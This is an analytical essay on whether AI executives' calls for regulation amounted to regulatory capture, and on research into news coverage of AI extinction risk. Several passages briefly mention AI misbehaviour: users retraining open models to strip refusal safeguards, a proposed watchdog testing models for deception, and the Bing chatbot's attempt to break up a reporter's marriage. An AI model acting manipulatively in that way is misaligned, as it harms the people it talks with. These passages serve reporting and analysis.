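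Open models are also harder to test before release. An examiner can check whether a closed model refuses to help with a biological weapon, and the company can keep that safeguard in place. But users can retrain an open model to remove the safeguard, so the examiner has to judge what the model could do for someone determined to misuse it. It is also unclear who should hold the licence for the thousands of modified versions other people make.

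A safety test applied equally to everyone could therefore pass a closed model and fail an open one with the same abilities. OpenAI and Anthropic would benefit even if the licence were free. LeCun's concern is much stronger here than a small firm's complaint about legal fees, because an exemption based on size would not address it.

Whether licensing would be regulatory capture depends on how dangerous the models are, which Hinton and LeCun disagreed about. Knowing the companies' motives would not settle that disagreement.

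### What OpenAI asked for in Brussels

Ng never produced a document showing what the companies' lobbyists wanted, but *Time* had published one four months before his accusation. For *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, Perrigo (2023) used freedom of information requests to obtain a seven-page paper that OpenAI had sent to European officials in September 2022. The European Union was then writing its AI Act, which puts the heaviest duties, including transparency and human oversight, on "high risk" systems.

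OpenAI wanted to keep its own products out of that category. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," the company wrote, though it accepted that customers might use the model in high-risk ways. It objected to an amendment covering systems whose text or images could pass for human work, because this might include its models "inadvertently". It asked for exceptions in education and employment so that, for example, a school could use AI to draft exam questions for a teacher to check. It also asked to be allowed to update a system quickly for safety reasons without a long official assessment first, which is sensible whatever the company's motives were.

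OpenAI got much of what it wanted. The version of the law that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not include the amendment and gave the makers of large general models a shorter list of duties. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group. Microsoft and Google had also lobbied for lighter rules, so it is impossible to tell how much of the outcome was due to OpenAI's paper.

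OpenAI was asking for weaker rules, whereas the capture argument is that the companies wanted strict ones. An official who knew about a meeting with OpenAI in June 2022 told Perrigo that the company "did not tell us what good regulation should look like". Nothing in Perrigo's report suggests that OpenAI asked Europe to require licences.

But lighter rules can also favour a large company, and the rules Microsoft and Google argued for are a better example of this than anything Altman told the Senate. They wanted the strictest duties to fall on businesses that use AI for something risky, not on the developers of the general models those businesses build on. Perrigo pointed out that those developers are often the larger companies. A small firm that built a recruitment tool on GPT-3 would have had to pay for compliance, while OpenAI collected its fees.

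The paper is limited evidence of hypocrisy, because the company could have changed its mind after writing it. OpenAI wrote it before releasing ChatGPT and eight months before Altman asked the Senate to require licences. OpenAI told *Time* that policymakers had requested its comments and that the law had "evolved substantially" since then. However, Altman was still complaining about the European law in May 2023, the same month he testified to the Senate.

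In Brussels OpenAI resisted strict duties for the products it was selling, while in Washington Altman proposed licences for products that did not exist yet, so the two positions are easier to reconcile than the headline suggests. An executive who sincerely believed that the danger lay in future systems would take both positions, but so would one who wanted to look responsible without changing anything he sold. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now was exasperated, and said that OpenAI boasted about its safety measures but refused when anyone proposed making them the legal minimum.

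### California in 2024, Washington in 2025

California's SB 1047 was a better test in 2024, because it was an actual bill with the kind of threshold Altman had described. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut down any model still under their control. The bill would not have created a licensing system, since nobody would have needed the state's permission to release a model.

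OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, the most important American AI safety bill of the period. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, wrote that it would slow innovation and that the federal government should deal with the risks it covered. Google and Meta also opposed the bill. In opposing it, OpenAI was on the same side as Ng and LeCun, who had accused lab leaders of wanting burdensome rules.

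Anthropic instead asked for a weaker bill, with no new state agency and no penalties for companies that had not yet caused harm. After legislators made many of these changes, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed it that September.

OpenAI's opposition to the bill is hard to reconcile with a plan to use safety laws against smaller competitors. But the bill exempted those competitors and put the burden on OpenAI, so the company also had a commercial reason to oppose it. Its stated preference for federal rules could have been sincere, or it could have been a way to delay regulation, since Congress rarely passes such laws. Anthropic's lukewarm support is some evidence of sincerity, because the bill would have imposed costs on it too. However, Anthropic already had a written safety policy and could expect to comply more cheaply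 than a rival without one.

In 2023, Altman asked for an agency that could require something close to government approval before powerful AI was released. When he returned to the Senate in May 2025, he told the Commerce Committee that requiring such approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership.

Altman's reversal on licensing is evidence against the capture argument. If he had wanted licences to hold off competitors, he would have had more reason to want them in 2025, when OpenAI had far more business to protect and more companies were trying to take it. But the reversal doesn't help his reputation for sincerity. He may have changed his mind about the danger, decided that licensing would help China, or noticed that a new administration disliked regulation. Ronan Farrow has described him as a people-pleaser, which would fit his testimony at both hearings.

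### Capture by weak rules

By early 2024, AI policy experts were mostly worried about something other than licences. Wei and colleagues interviewed American, British and European experts in 17 sessions that January and February, including congressional staff, academics and think-tank researchers. None of them then worked for a company that built general-purpose models.

Most of them feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three mentioned the use of regulation to affect competition, and two of them doubted that it was happening. One was the economist who thought barriers to entry were irrelevant to billion-dollar training runs. The other said that AI companies were not yet trying to build such barriers because their products were not yet commercially successful.

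Wei and colleagues therefore define capture more broadly than Stigler did. They count industry influence as capture only if it leads to a policy that harms the public interest, whether the policy is too lax or too strict. They don't count influence alone, because officials need technical advice and some of it is good. Most of the experts did not think American AI policy had been captured at that point.

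One former congressional staff member said a large company could benefit in a subtler way, by asking the government to turn its existing practices into law. The company would then spend little extra to comply, while its competitors would have to raise their practices to the same standard. This would explain why a company might support a rule that looks expensive, and this version of the capture argument best fits Anthropic's position on SB 1047.

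The interviews also suggest that open-source developers were not simply the victims. An expert at a European think tank said companies had tried to weaken the AI Act by pressing for a very broad open-source exemption and for a higher computing threshold, so that fewer models would count as advanced. Two interviewees mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister who joined the startup Mistral and lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it. Companies can also lobby over thresholds and exemptions, which Altman had recommended to the Senate as protection for small developers.

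Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some people who allege regulatory capture, "particularly when corporate actors levy accusations" that suit their own interests. Their examples include LeCun and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. This is a fair point about the accusers' motives, but it doesn't address their evidence. Andreessen could be right that OpenAI wanted strict rules even if he could profit from weak ones.

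Seventeen interviews can show what informed people were worried about, but not how often companies succeeded. The interviewers also showed the experts a list of methods of influence, which may have prompted some answers. Wei and colleagues write that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. This would be damaging for the executives, but one of the two sources they cite is Perrigo's article, so the claim is only partly independent of what *Time* had already reported.

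In a larger study two years later, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 ways in which companies and governments can bring about capture, from lobbying and political donations to ignoring existing laws. They counted 249 instances in 100 news articles, 75 from Reuters and 25 from a collection that they and other experts had made.

Birhane and colleagues found arguments that served to excuse capture in 49 of the 100 articles, and sorted them into 11 groups. The most common argument, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles. Complaints about red tape appeared in 15, followed by appeals to the national interest and to competitiveness. None of the 11 groups covers the argument that AI is so dangerous that only a few companies should build it. One of the 27 methods is playing down the risks, whereas Ng accused the companies of exaggerating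 them.

This fits what Wei's experts feared. It also poses a problem for the capture argument, because a third of the Reuters articles came from the months around the British summit, when Ng and LeCun were making their accusations. The evidence is not conclusive, because another of the 27 methods is "hyping technologies", and a reader could count a frightening prediction as an example of that.

The counts are also rough. Two people read each article separately, and at first they chose exactly the same methods for only 21 of the 100. For 35 articles they had none in common, and they settled the differences by discussion. Lobbying turned up in 40 per cent of the articles from the experts' collection but in only 3 per cent of those from Reuters, so the result depended heavily on which articles were chosen. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture takes place.

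In May 2023, Greg Brockman joined Altman in proposing international inspections. He and Andreessen's firm were later among the backers of a political fund that pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote "industry-friendly policies".

### Three proposals in 2026

Fear of regulatory capture returned in the summer of 2026, when all three chief executives published plans for regulation within about five weeks. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compared the plans in July. Each man had modelled his plan on an existing regulator.

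| Executive | Model | Who would be in charge | Power over new AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | The Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft | A federal agency | Could block a release from the first day |
| Hassabis | FINRA, the private body that polices American stockbrokers | An industry-funded body under federal oversight | Voluntary tests at first, perhaps compulsory later |
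| Altman | The International Atomic Energy Agency | An international forum led by the United States | Would certify companies and countries, with access to models and markets as leverage |

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all wanted independent testing of the small group of models powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. Axios pointed out that these companies already had the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, while startups and open-source developers would find it much harder. Those smaller developers would face that difficulty only if their models were powerful enough to need certification.

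Hassabis's plan is the most detailed in the coverage, and both sides of the argument could cite parts of it. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, companies would share a model up to 30 days before release, and the watchdog would test it for deception and for dangerous hacking and biology skills. Independent experts would hold most board seats, with places for industry, government and open-source representatives. A 30-day wait is short, and an independent majority is a sensible protection against capture.

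On the other hand, the leading companies would pay for the body and be its first users. They could help shape the tests while these were voluntary, and their competitors might later have to pass the same tests to sell in the United States. That is close to the method the former congressional staff member had described to Wei. The rules would also cover both open and closed models, and open models are hard to license because nobody can recall them. A certificate can help sales as well as public safety, and Hassabis told Axios that being important enough to need testing would be "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset to have".

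By then the executives had another reason to want rules, unrelated to competitors. After the Trump administration's sudden export-control order, Anthropic had spent two and a half weeks negotiating the release of its most powerful models with no established procedure to follow. OpenAI had agreed to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to customers approved by the government. Without licensing, a company in 2023 could expect to be left alone, but in 2026 it risked another sudden order. A company might well prefer a predictable regulator to that risk, even if it cared about neither extinction nor its rivals.

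The companies took different positions on open models that July, which does not fit a common plan to suppress them. Google and OpenAI joined Meta and Microsoft in signing a letter in support of open-weight AI, organised by Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Anthropic's Amodei was more restrictive. He called for compulsory safety testing, and for tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips and on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one, but he did not ask for a ban on open models.

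Amodei's requests about China are the clearest case of a chief executive asking the government to hold back identifiable competitors. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, had just come close to the best American models, and controls on chips and distillation would have made the next version harder to build. If he was right about the danger, the controls would also have slowed the spread of dangerous abilities. Either commercial interest or concern for the public could therefore explain his requests.

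### Anthropic's bill and the antitrust suit

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Amodei's company, Anthropic, had been circulating in Congress. Amodei had publicly asked for an agency that could block a dangerous model immediately. But under the bill, according to The Next Web, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. Model evaluators would not need a licence. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, and safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

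The difference is considerable and in the same direction as OpenAI's 2022 paper. A company that wanted a strict regulator to keep competitors out would not require the regulator to go to court first, since that requirement would protect a startup's model as much as Anthropic's. The bill is better evidence for what Wei's experts feared, that a company would support regulation in principle but ask for a mild version.

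Amodei's public proposal may still have been sincere. Lobbyists often draft what they think can pass, and Anthropic may have judged that Congress would reject a stronger agency. The company also said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

A lawsuit filed a month earlier, on 18 September, came closer to the original accusation. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, claiming that public support by the companies' leaders for slowing down AI development amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. The theory resembles the capture argument, but without a role for the government. If the leading companies slow down together, none of them has to spend as much to keep up, and customers wait longer for better products.

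The subscribers will have to show that the companies agreed on something. Several executives can say publicly that a slowdown might be wise without having made a deal, and their companies kept releasing new models throughout the year. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption so that companies could discuss safety, which suggests that he took the legal risk seriously. Altman had said that safety work did not have to wait for an exemption.

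The suit cannot easily test Ng and LeCun's accusation, because American courts generally protect companies that ask the government for a rule, even to harm a competitor. But if a judge lets the case proceed, the subscribers could demand the companies' internal messages about slowing down, which would be better evidence of motive than a complaint, a manifesto or a Senate transcript.

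## What do studies of the coverage and critics of the press show?

The ten reports compared by hand show how some newsrooms handled the May statement, but not how common each approach was. Several research teams have since counted words, headlines or topics across much larger samples. Most wanted to know how the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 changed coverage of AI, so their samples often end six months later, just as the three chief executives signed the statement.

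### How much talk of danger?

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) is the largest of the before-and-after studies. It covers 5,846 articles published between 31 May 2022 and 31 May 2023 on 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, including the BBC, CNN, Fox News, the Daily Mail and the Times of India.

Ryazanov and his colleagues picked out the 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI and ran them through a program that labels "semantic frames", the kinds of situation that words describe. In a sentence about artists warning against AI-generated images, for example, the word "warning" calls up a frame named Warning, with the artists as the speaker and the images as the topic. The program found about 420,000 frames. The researchers chose 19 types related to danger, crime, weapons or deceit, and compared how common they were before and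 after ChatGPT's release.

Danger frames rose from 1.76 per cent of the total before the launch to 2.19 per cent afterwards, and the share of articles containing at least one rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent. Both increases were modest. Coverage grew far more, from an average of 132 articles a month to 842, and the number of danger frames rose from 861 to 8,146.

Someone who read only articles about AI would therefore have seen slightly more talk of danger than before, while a general news reader would have seen much more, mostly because coverage of AI had suddenly grown. The small shift that researchers measured is consistent with people's memories of a flood of alarming stories.

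The researchers also read 400 of the danger sentences, half from before ChatGPT's launch and half from after. Two of them independently judged whether each sentence presented AI as the source of the danger, rather than as neutral or a protection against it. One found that 35 per cent did before the launch and 64 per cent after, and the other found 31 and 67.5 per cent. This change is much bigger than the one in the frame counts. Before the launch, AI had often appeared near words like "risk" without being presented as the danger.

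The program analyzed only sentences that named AI, so it would have missed "It could kill everyone" if "AI" appeared only in the previous sentence. The sample also leaves out subscription sites, including the New York Times and the Washington Post.

British headlines look more alarming. *'What they're not telling you about ChatGPT'* (Roe and Perkins, 2023) sorted 671 headlines from 1 January to 30 May 2023 into themes. The biggest theme was "impending danger", with 248 headlines (37 per cent). Another 26 per cent explained the technology or announced a new product, 13 per cent described benefits, and 11 per cent described AI's failures or misuse. The rest were jokes, journalists' experiments with chatbots and headlines that fitted no other category.

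The 37 per cent includes headlines that are not about extinction, such as the Daily Mail's "Rise of the bots! AI to put quarter of jobs at risk". It also includes the Telegraph's headline on Altman's Senate hearing, "AI threatens 'significant harm', admits chatbot boss". Altman was one of the three chief executives, but neither the headline nor his answer mentioned extinction. Roe and Perkins found few differences between left-wing and right-wing papers. About a third of the headlines in both the Guardian and the Telegraph fell under "impending danger", although nearly half did in the Times.

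In a third study, *An Alien in the Newsroom*, Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024) built an index of "AI anxiety", their term for the feeling that AI is an alien force that nobody made or controls. They applied it to 1,682 headlines from ten newspapers in Britain, Spain, France, Germany and the United States, covering the six months on either side of ChatGPT's launch. The index combines nine features of a headline. It goes up if AI is the subject of the sentence, if AI does something human, or if the headline mentions a threat such as machines replacing people or escaping control. It also goes up with question marks, pronouns, easy words and references to the future, and goes down if the headline names particular people or places.

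Anxiety in the coverage rose by 10.6 per cent overall after ChatGPT's launch. It rose by 61 per cent in the five regional papers but fell by 7 per cent in the five national ones, which include the New York Times, the Guardian and Le Monde. Sanguinetti and Palomo think coverage stayed calmer at papers that had followed AI for years than at those that rushed to cover it after the launch.

Their explanation is plausible, but the regional figure probably exaggerates the change. It is larger than the rise at any single regional paper, which was 59 per cent at La Voz de Galicia, 50 per cent at the San Francisco Chronicle, 19 per cent at the Münchner Merkur and 16 per cent at the Manchester Evening News. La Voz de Galicia had the calmest headlines of all ten papers and had published a lot about AI before ChatGPT. Its AI coverage then only doubled, while that of the other three grew between 11-fold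 and 38-fold. Some of the regional rise may therefore come from La Voz de Galicia's smaller share of the coverage, and not from headlines at any paper becoming more fearful.

The features the index measures are also rather loosely related. Its internal consistency is 0.587, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. A cheerful headline about whether AI will plan your next holiday has several of the features that raise a headline's index score.

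Sanguinetti and Palomo also measured positive and negative sentiment. Negative headlines became more common after ChatGPT and positive ones less common, but positive headlines still outnumbered negative ones. In the British sample, headlines about danger outnumbered those about benefits by almost three to one. The two results are hard to compare because the first comes from software that scores emotion and the second from two people who sorted headlines by subject. Such software can misread a headline like El País's "Artificial intelligence to detect breast cancer in the poorest women", which is good news but contains several unhappy words.

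Before ChatGPT, coverage of AI in the most prestigious American newspapers was generally cautious and focused more on what AI was already doing than on what it might do one day. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) found this in 208 articles about AI that the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal published between July 2021 and June 2022.

João Magalhães of the University of Manchester and Rik Smit of the University of Groningen came to a similar view of AI coverage in the New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023. In *Less hype, more drama*, they found the three newspapers more critical than earlier accounts had assumed. The newspapers did not simply amplify hype, but this does not mean that criticism outweighed it. They also found that all three compared AI with nuclear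 weapons or climate change, as the May statement did with nuclear war.

### Danger and extinction

None of these results shows how much of the coverage was about human extinction. The study by Ryazanov and colleagues offers the best clues because it lists each type of danger separately.

The Warning frame grew the most, to three times its earlier share, and the share of frames for risky situations nearly doubled. The Catastrophe frame, which covers disasters of all sorts, fell from 0.13 to 0.12 per cent of all frames, and the Killing frame rose only from 0.09 to 0.12 per cent, a change that could easily be chance. Journalists were writing much more about people warning of AI and about AI being risky, but catastrophe and death did not take up a larger share of their coverage.

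Two researchers who read the sentences by hand found a similar pattern. AI appeared more often as a source of danger, mainly because of specific misuse such as fraud, abusive deepfakes and cheating in exams. The second reason was broad or unspecified threats, which roughly doubled, from 13 to 28 per cent of the danger sentences by one researcher's count and from 16 to 30.5 per cent by the other's. Extinction warnings would mostly belong in this second group, along with any other unexplained mention of "the dangers of AI". The growth of vague threats fits Andrew Ng's complaint in October 2023 and the ten May reports, none of which explained how AI might cause extinction.

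Both before and after the launch, about 1.9 per cent of articles mentioned artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for a system that can do most things as well as a person. Ryazanov and colleagues were surprised that this share did not grow. The number of articles mentioning AGI still rose from 15 to 100.

These figures also come closest to testing the distraction argument in news coverage. Stories about fraud and abuse grew along with stories about unspecified threats, when they should have shrunk if vague talk of doom had been pushing present harms out of the news. But the sample ends the day after the May statement came out, so it cannot show what happened once extinction had been on the front pages. Fraud is also not the harm that critics such as Joy Buolamwini were most worried about.

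In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) searched leading Swedish newspapers from 2000 to 25 October 2023 and found 74 opinion pieces that were really about AI. They classified 31 as mainly about short-term risks, meaning concrete problems such as racial bias in facial recognition, and 11 as mainly about long-term risks, meaning hypothetical or existential dangers. The other 32 made no argument about risk. Both kinds of risk article became more frequent after ChatGPT's release, but those about short-term risks increased faster.

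Academics wrote eight of the 11 pieces about long-term risk, and another two had authors from both universities and industry. One mathematician wrote or co-wrote four. No politician or campaign group wrote one, and neither did any of the computer scientists, who focused on short-term risks. Only one piece came from industry alone, so it is hard to describe the Swedish debate about extinction as a corporate campaign.

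The sample of 74 articles is small, the "long-term" category is broader than extinction, and only one person classified each article. One of the researchers, Moa Johansson, had co-written two of the articles, including one whose Swedish title means roughly "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems". She disclosed this, and a colleague classified both articles.

Of the studies, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covers the longest period after the May statement. The researchers collected articles from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to summarise every harm that each article reported and sort the harms into seven groups. The model found harms in 12,385 articles. Its sorting matched the researchers' own well on a test set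 of 300 harms.

In American outlets, 37 per cent of these articles reported social, economic or environmental damage, such as inequality, and 31 per cent reported malicious use, such as cyberattacks and disinformation. Only 20 per cent reported risks in the category for the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems, which would include extinction but also includes chatbots with easily broken safeguards. British outlets reported malicious use slightly more often than economic damage, while South African outlets reported economic damage far more often than any other risk.

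Over nearly three years, even the group that includes extinction received much less coverage than present harms. This counts against the claim that extinction took over the news. It does not refute the distraction argument, because the researchers combined the whole period. Present harms could have led throughout and still lost some ground in the summer of 2023.

Allaham and colleagues also compared American outlets by political leaning. Among articles in the safety group, right-wing outlets wrote more about AI causing mass harm or extinction, while left-wing ones wrote more about unreliable chatbots. The researchers illustrate this difference with quotations but give no counts, and only about 6 per cent of the American articles came from outlets they classed as right-wing. The comparison gives some reason to doubt that fear of extinction was confined to one political side, but it supports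 little beyond that.

Student research comes closest to studying coverage of AI extinction risk on its own. For a master's thesis at the London School of Economics, *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, Horváthová (2025) searched for British newspaper articles that mentioned AI as a threat to human existence. She found 196, published in 33 newspapers between 30 November 2022 and 30 May 2023, with a peak in May. Most mentioned the threat only in passing.

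The table shows how little of this research could have picked up the reaction to the May statement, which appeared on 30 May 2023.

| Study | Material | Sample ends | Extinction counted separately? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicsek and colleagues | 208 articles, three American papers | 30 June 2022 | No |
| Roe and Perkins | 671 British headlines | 30 May 2023 | No |
| Horváthová | 196 British articles, five of them read closely | 30 May 2023 | Yes |
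| Ryazanov and colleagues | 5,846 articles, 18 sites | 31 May 2023 | No |
| Sanguinetti and Palomo | 1,682 headlines, ten papers | 31 May 2023 | No |
| University of Manchester | Three papers | September 2023 | No |
| Bruinsma and colleagues | 74 Swedish opinion pieces | 25 October 2023 | Only as part of long-term risk |
| Allaham and colleagues | 12,385 articles reporting harms, six countries | October 2024 | No |

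### Who got quoted?

The studies contain even less about the chief executives. No team counted how often Altman, Hassabis or Amodei warned of extinction, how often a critic appeared in the same article, or how often the reporter mentioned what the executives might gain.

Indirect evidence suggests that powerful people became more prominent in the coverage. Ryazanov and colleagues found that the leadership frame, evoked by words such as "CEO" and "president", rose from 0.62 to 1.06 per cent of all frames after ChatGPT's release. Frames for people making statements also rose. But the leadership frame includes politicians such as Rishi Sunak as well as executives such as Sam Altman, and it does not separate Altman's product announcements from his predictions of disaster.

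Horváthová did look at who was speaking, in a close reading of five of her 196 articles. The five relied heavily on a few men, above all Altman, Elon Musk and Geoffrey Hinton. They grouped technology executives and academics together as "experts", a word that also blurred the difference between the two in the headlines of 30 May. Typically, an article quoted an influential person on the threat and then changed the subject without explaining how the disaster would happen.

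One of the five was the Independent's report on the May statement. It quoted the signatories and, in her reading, took the threat at face value. Only one of the five, a Guardian opinion piece by the novelist Stephen Marche, really questioned the motives of the people giving the warnings. Marche argued two weeks before the May statement that talk of AI doom was a form of advertising.

Horváthová's finding agrees with the hand comparison of the May reports, but her study is a student's qualitative work, and the two are not independent measurements of a rate. She chose the five articles because they differed from one another, so "one in five" cannot be generalized to British newspapers as a whole. She says she is left-wing, opposes talk of distant apocalypse, and chose the topic because the coverage had struck her. She makes occasional factual errors, such as naming the philosopher Nick Bostrom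 as the founder of the Future of Life Institute.

The press already relied on industry sources for AI coverage before 2023. Horváthová cites research by J. Scott Brennen and colleagues on British coverage in 2018, which found that a third of the different sources quoted on AI came from industry, nearly twice as many as from universities. Musk alone appeared in 12 per cent of the articles.

The technology writer Karl Bode was still complaining in 2026 about reporting that repeats executives' claims. A study by Vicsek and colleagues gives this complaint some support, though its evidence predates ChatGPT. They found that articles quoting only people talking about AI tools they had developed or were selling were more positive than articles with other sources.

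This result also shows how unusual the extinction warnings were. Reporters who repeat what executives say about their products normally write flattering articles, but in May 2023 the same habit produced frightening ones. That habit could therefore explain both the hype that Bode dislikes and the alarm that other critics dislike, even if nobody in the newsroom wanted either. In both cases, the remedy would be to interview someone who does not work for the company.

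### Fear and readership

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who in 2023 had compared the warnings to the panic over Facebook, argues instead in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* that outlets favoured stories about doom because people read them.

Weiss-Blatt's most striking evidence is a deleted tweet by the Guardian writer Steve Rose. He had written one article on the best that could happen with AI and one on the worst, and said the second had drawn five times as many readers. Its headline quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky saying, "Everyone on Earth could fall over dead in the same second." Weiss-Blatt also cites Ian Hogarth, who said his essay on the race to "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the Financial Times website the day it came out. She also cites Microsoft's Kevin Scott, who said Kevin Roose's conversation with the Bing chatbot, which had tried to break up Roose's marriage,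 was among the most-read stories in the history of the New York Times.

Frightening stories probably do attract readers, as several of the journalists Weiss-Blatt interviewed assumed, but the evidence here is three anecdotes about popular articles, with no count of the alarming articles that drew few readers. Only Rose's comparison has a control, and it involves just two articles, whose headlines may not have been equally good. The Bing story was not about extinction, and a chatbot declaring its love would probably have attracted readers whatever they thought about that risk.

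Readers' liking for a kind of story also does not prove that editors printed it for that reason. If editors had chosen stories for traffic and doom really drew five times the readers, coverage should have shifted towards danger more than Ryazanov and colleagues measured, and cheerful headlines should not have remained the majority in the ten papers that Sanguinetti and Palomo studied.

The anxiety index offers slight evidence of competition for clicks. In the national papers, only three of its nine features became more common after ChatGPT: pronouns, easier wording and references to an uncertain future. These are standard ways to get people to open an article. The share of national headlines that mentioned a frightening scenario fell, so these papers seem to have tried to attract readers more through curiosity than fear. In the regional papers, frightening scenarios became more common.

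Timothy B. Lee, a technology journalist whom Weiss-Blatt quotes, has pointed out that money can affect coverage even when no one sets out to frighten readers. Shallow stories take fewer resources to produce, and competition discourages reporters from writing deeper ones. The May statement was well suited to shallow coverage because a reporter could write it up in an hour without understanding the argument for it.

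Journalists also have a more respectable reason to publish negative news. Ryan Heath, then at Axios, told Weiss-Blatt that "there's no accountability in congratulating a company for achieving great AI". He is right that journalists should look for what might go wrong. But printing an executive's warning does not hold the executive to account unless the reporter also asks why the company is still building the technology.

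### Missing context

Weiss-Blatt also complains that reporters seldom explained where the idea of extinction by AI came from. She traces it to two overlapping movements. The rationalists grew up around Yudkowsky's writing and the website LessWrong, and effective altruists try to work out where donations do the most good. She names Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried as the movements' biggest funders. She notes that the Future of Life Institute, which organised the March letter, received more than half a billion dollars in cryptocurrency in 2021.

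The complaint is mostly fair. The news reports of 30 May 2023 generally described the Center for AI Safety only as a nonprofit, although MIT Technology Review published an account that June of how the idea had spread. Horváthová, whose politics are very different from Weiss-Blatt's, noticed the same omission. All five articles she studied mentioned people or organisations that she connects with effective altruism, but none mentioned the movement.

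Knowing this history would not necessarily have made readers trust the warnings less. Weiss-Blatt quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, boasting that its ideas had heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. Habryka mentions that Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit, a conference organised by Yudkowsky's institute, and that Ilya Sutskever attended a rationalist workshop in 2015. If Habryka is right, the executives got the worry from this subculture years before they had chatbots to sell, which counts against the argument that the warnings were marketing. But it also means that the signatories did not all reach their conclusion independently, which makes the long list of names weaker evidence than it looked.

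Weiss-Blatt is not neutral. She writes that "AI optimists build" while "doomsayers" try to stop them "by any means necessary", and she calls the scenarios "riddled with holes" without saying what the holes are. Her advice to ask who is giving a warning and who pays for their work is good, and it applies equally to people who say there is nothing to worry about.

She also suggests that the alarm had consequences, since strict AI bills appeared around the world shortly afterwards. John Mecklin of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists told the Columbia Journalism Review in June 2023 that he hoped for a similar result. The two disagree about whether that would be good, but both assume that the coverage could influence governments. None of the content studies tested this assumption, and committees of the European Parliament had already backed a tougher draft of the EU's AI Act when the May statement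 appeared.

In the three newspapers Magalhães studied with Smit, journalists treated AI's arrival as unavoidable and only its direction as open. By doing so, he told the University of Manchester, they "ended up serving the interests of Big Tech". He would have liked them to give more space to people who call for radical resistance to the way companies develop and release AI.

His criticism fits the profiles of Altman better than the coverage of the March letter, which called for a pause. Weiss-Blatt thinks such coverage gave too much room to people who wanted to halt AI, while Magalhães thinks opponents of the companies got too little. Settling their disagreement would require a count of how often news reports presented stopping AI development as a real option, and nobody has published one for 2023.
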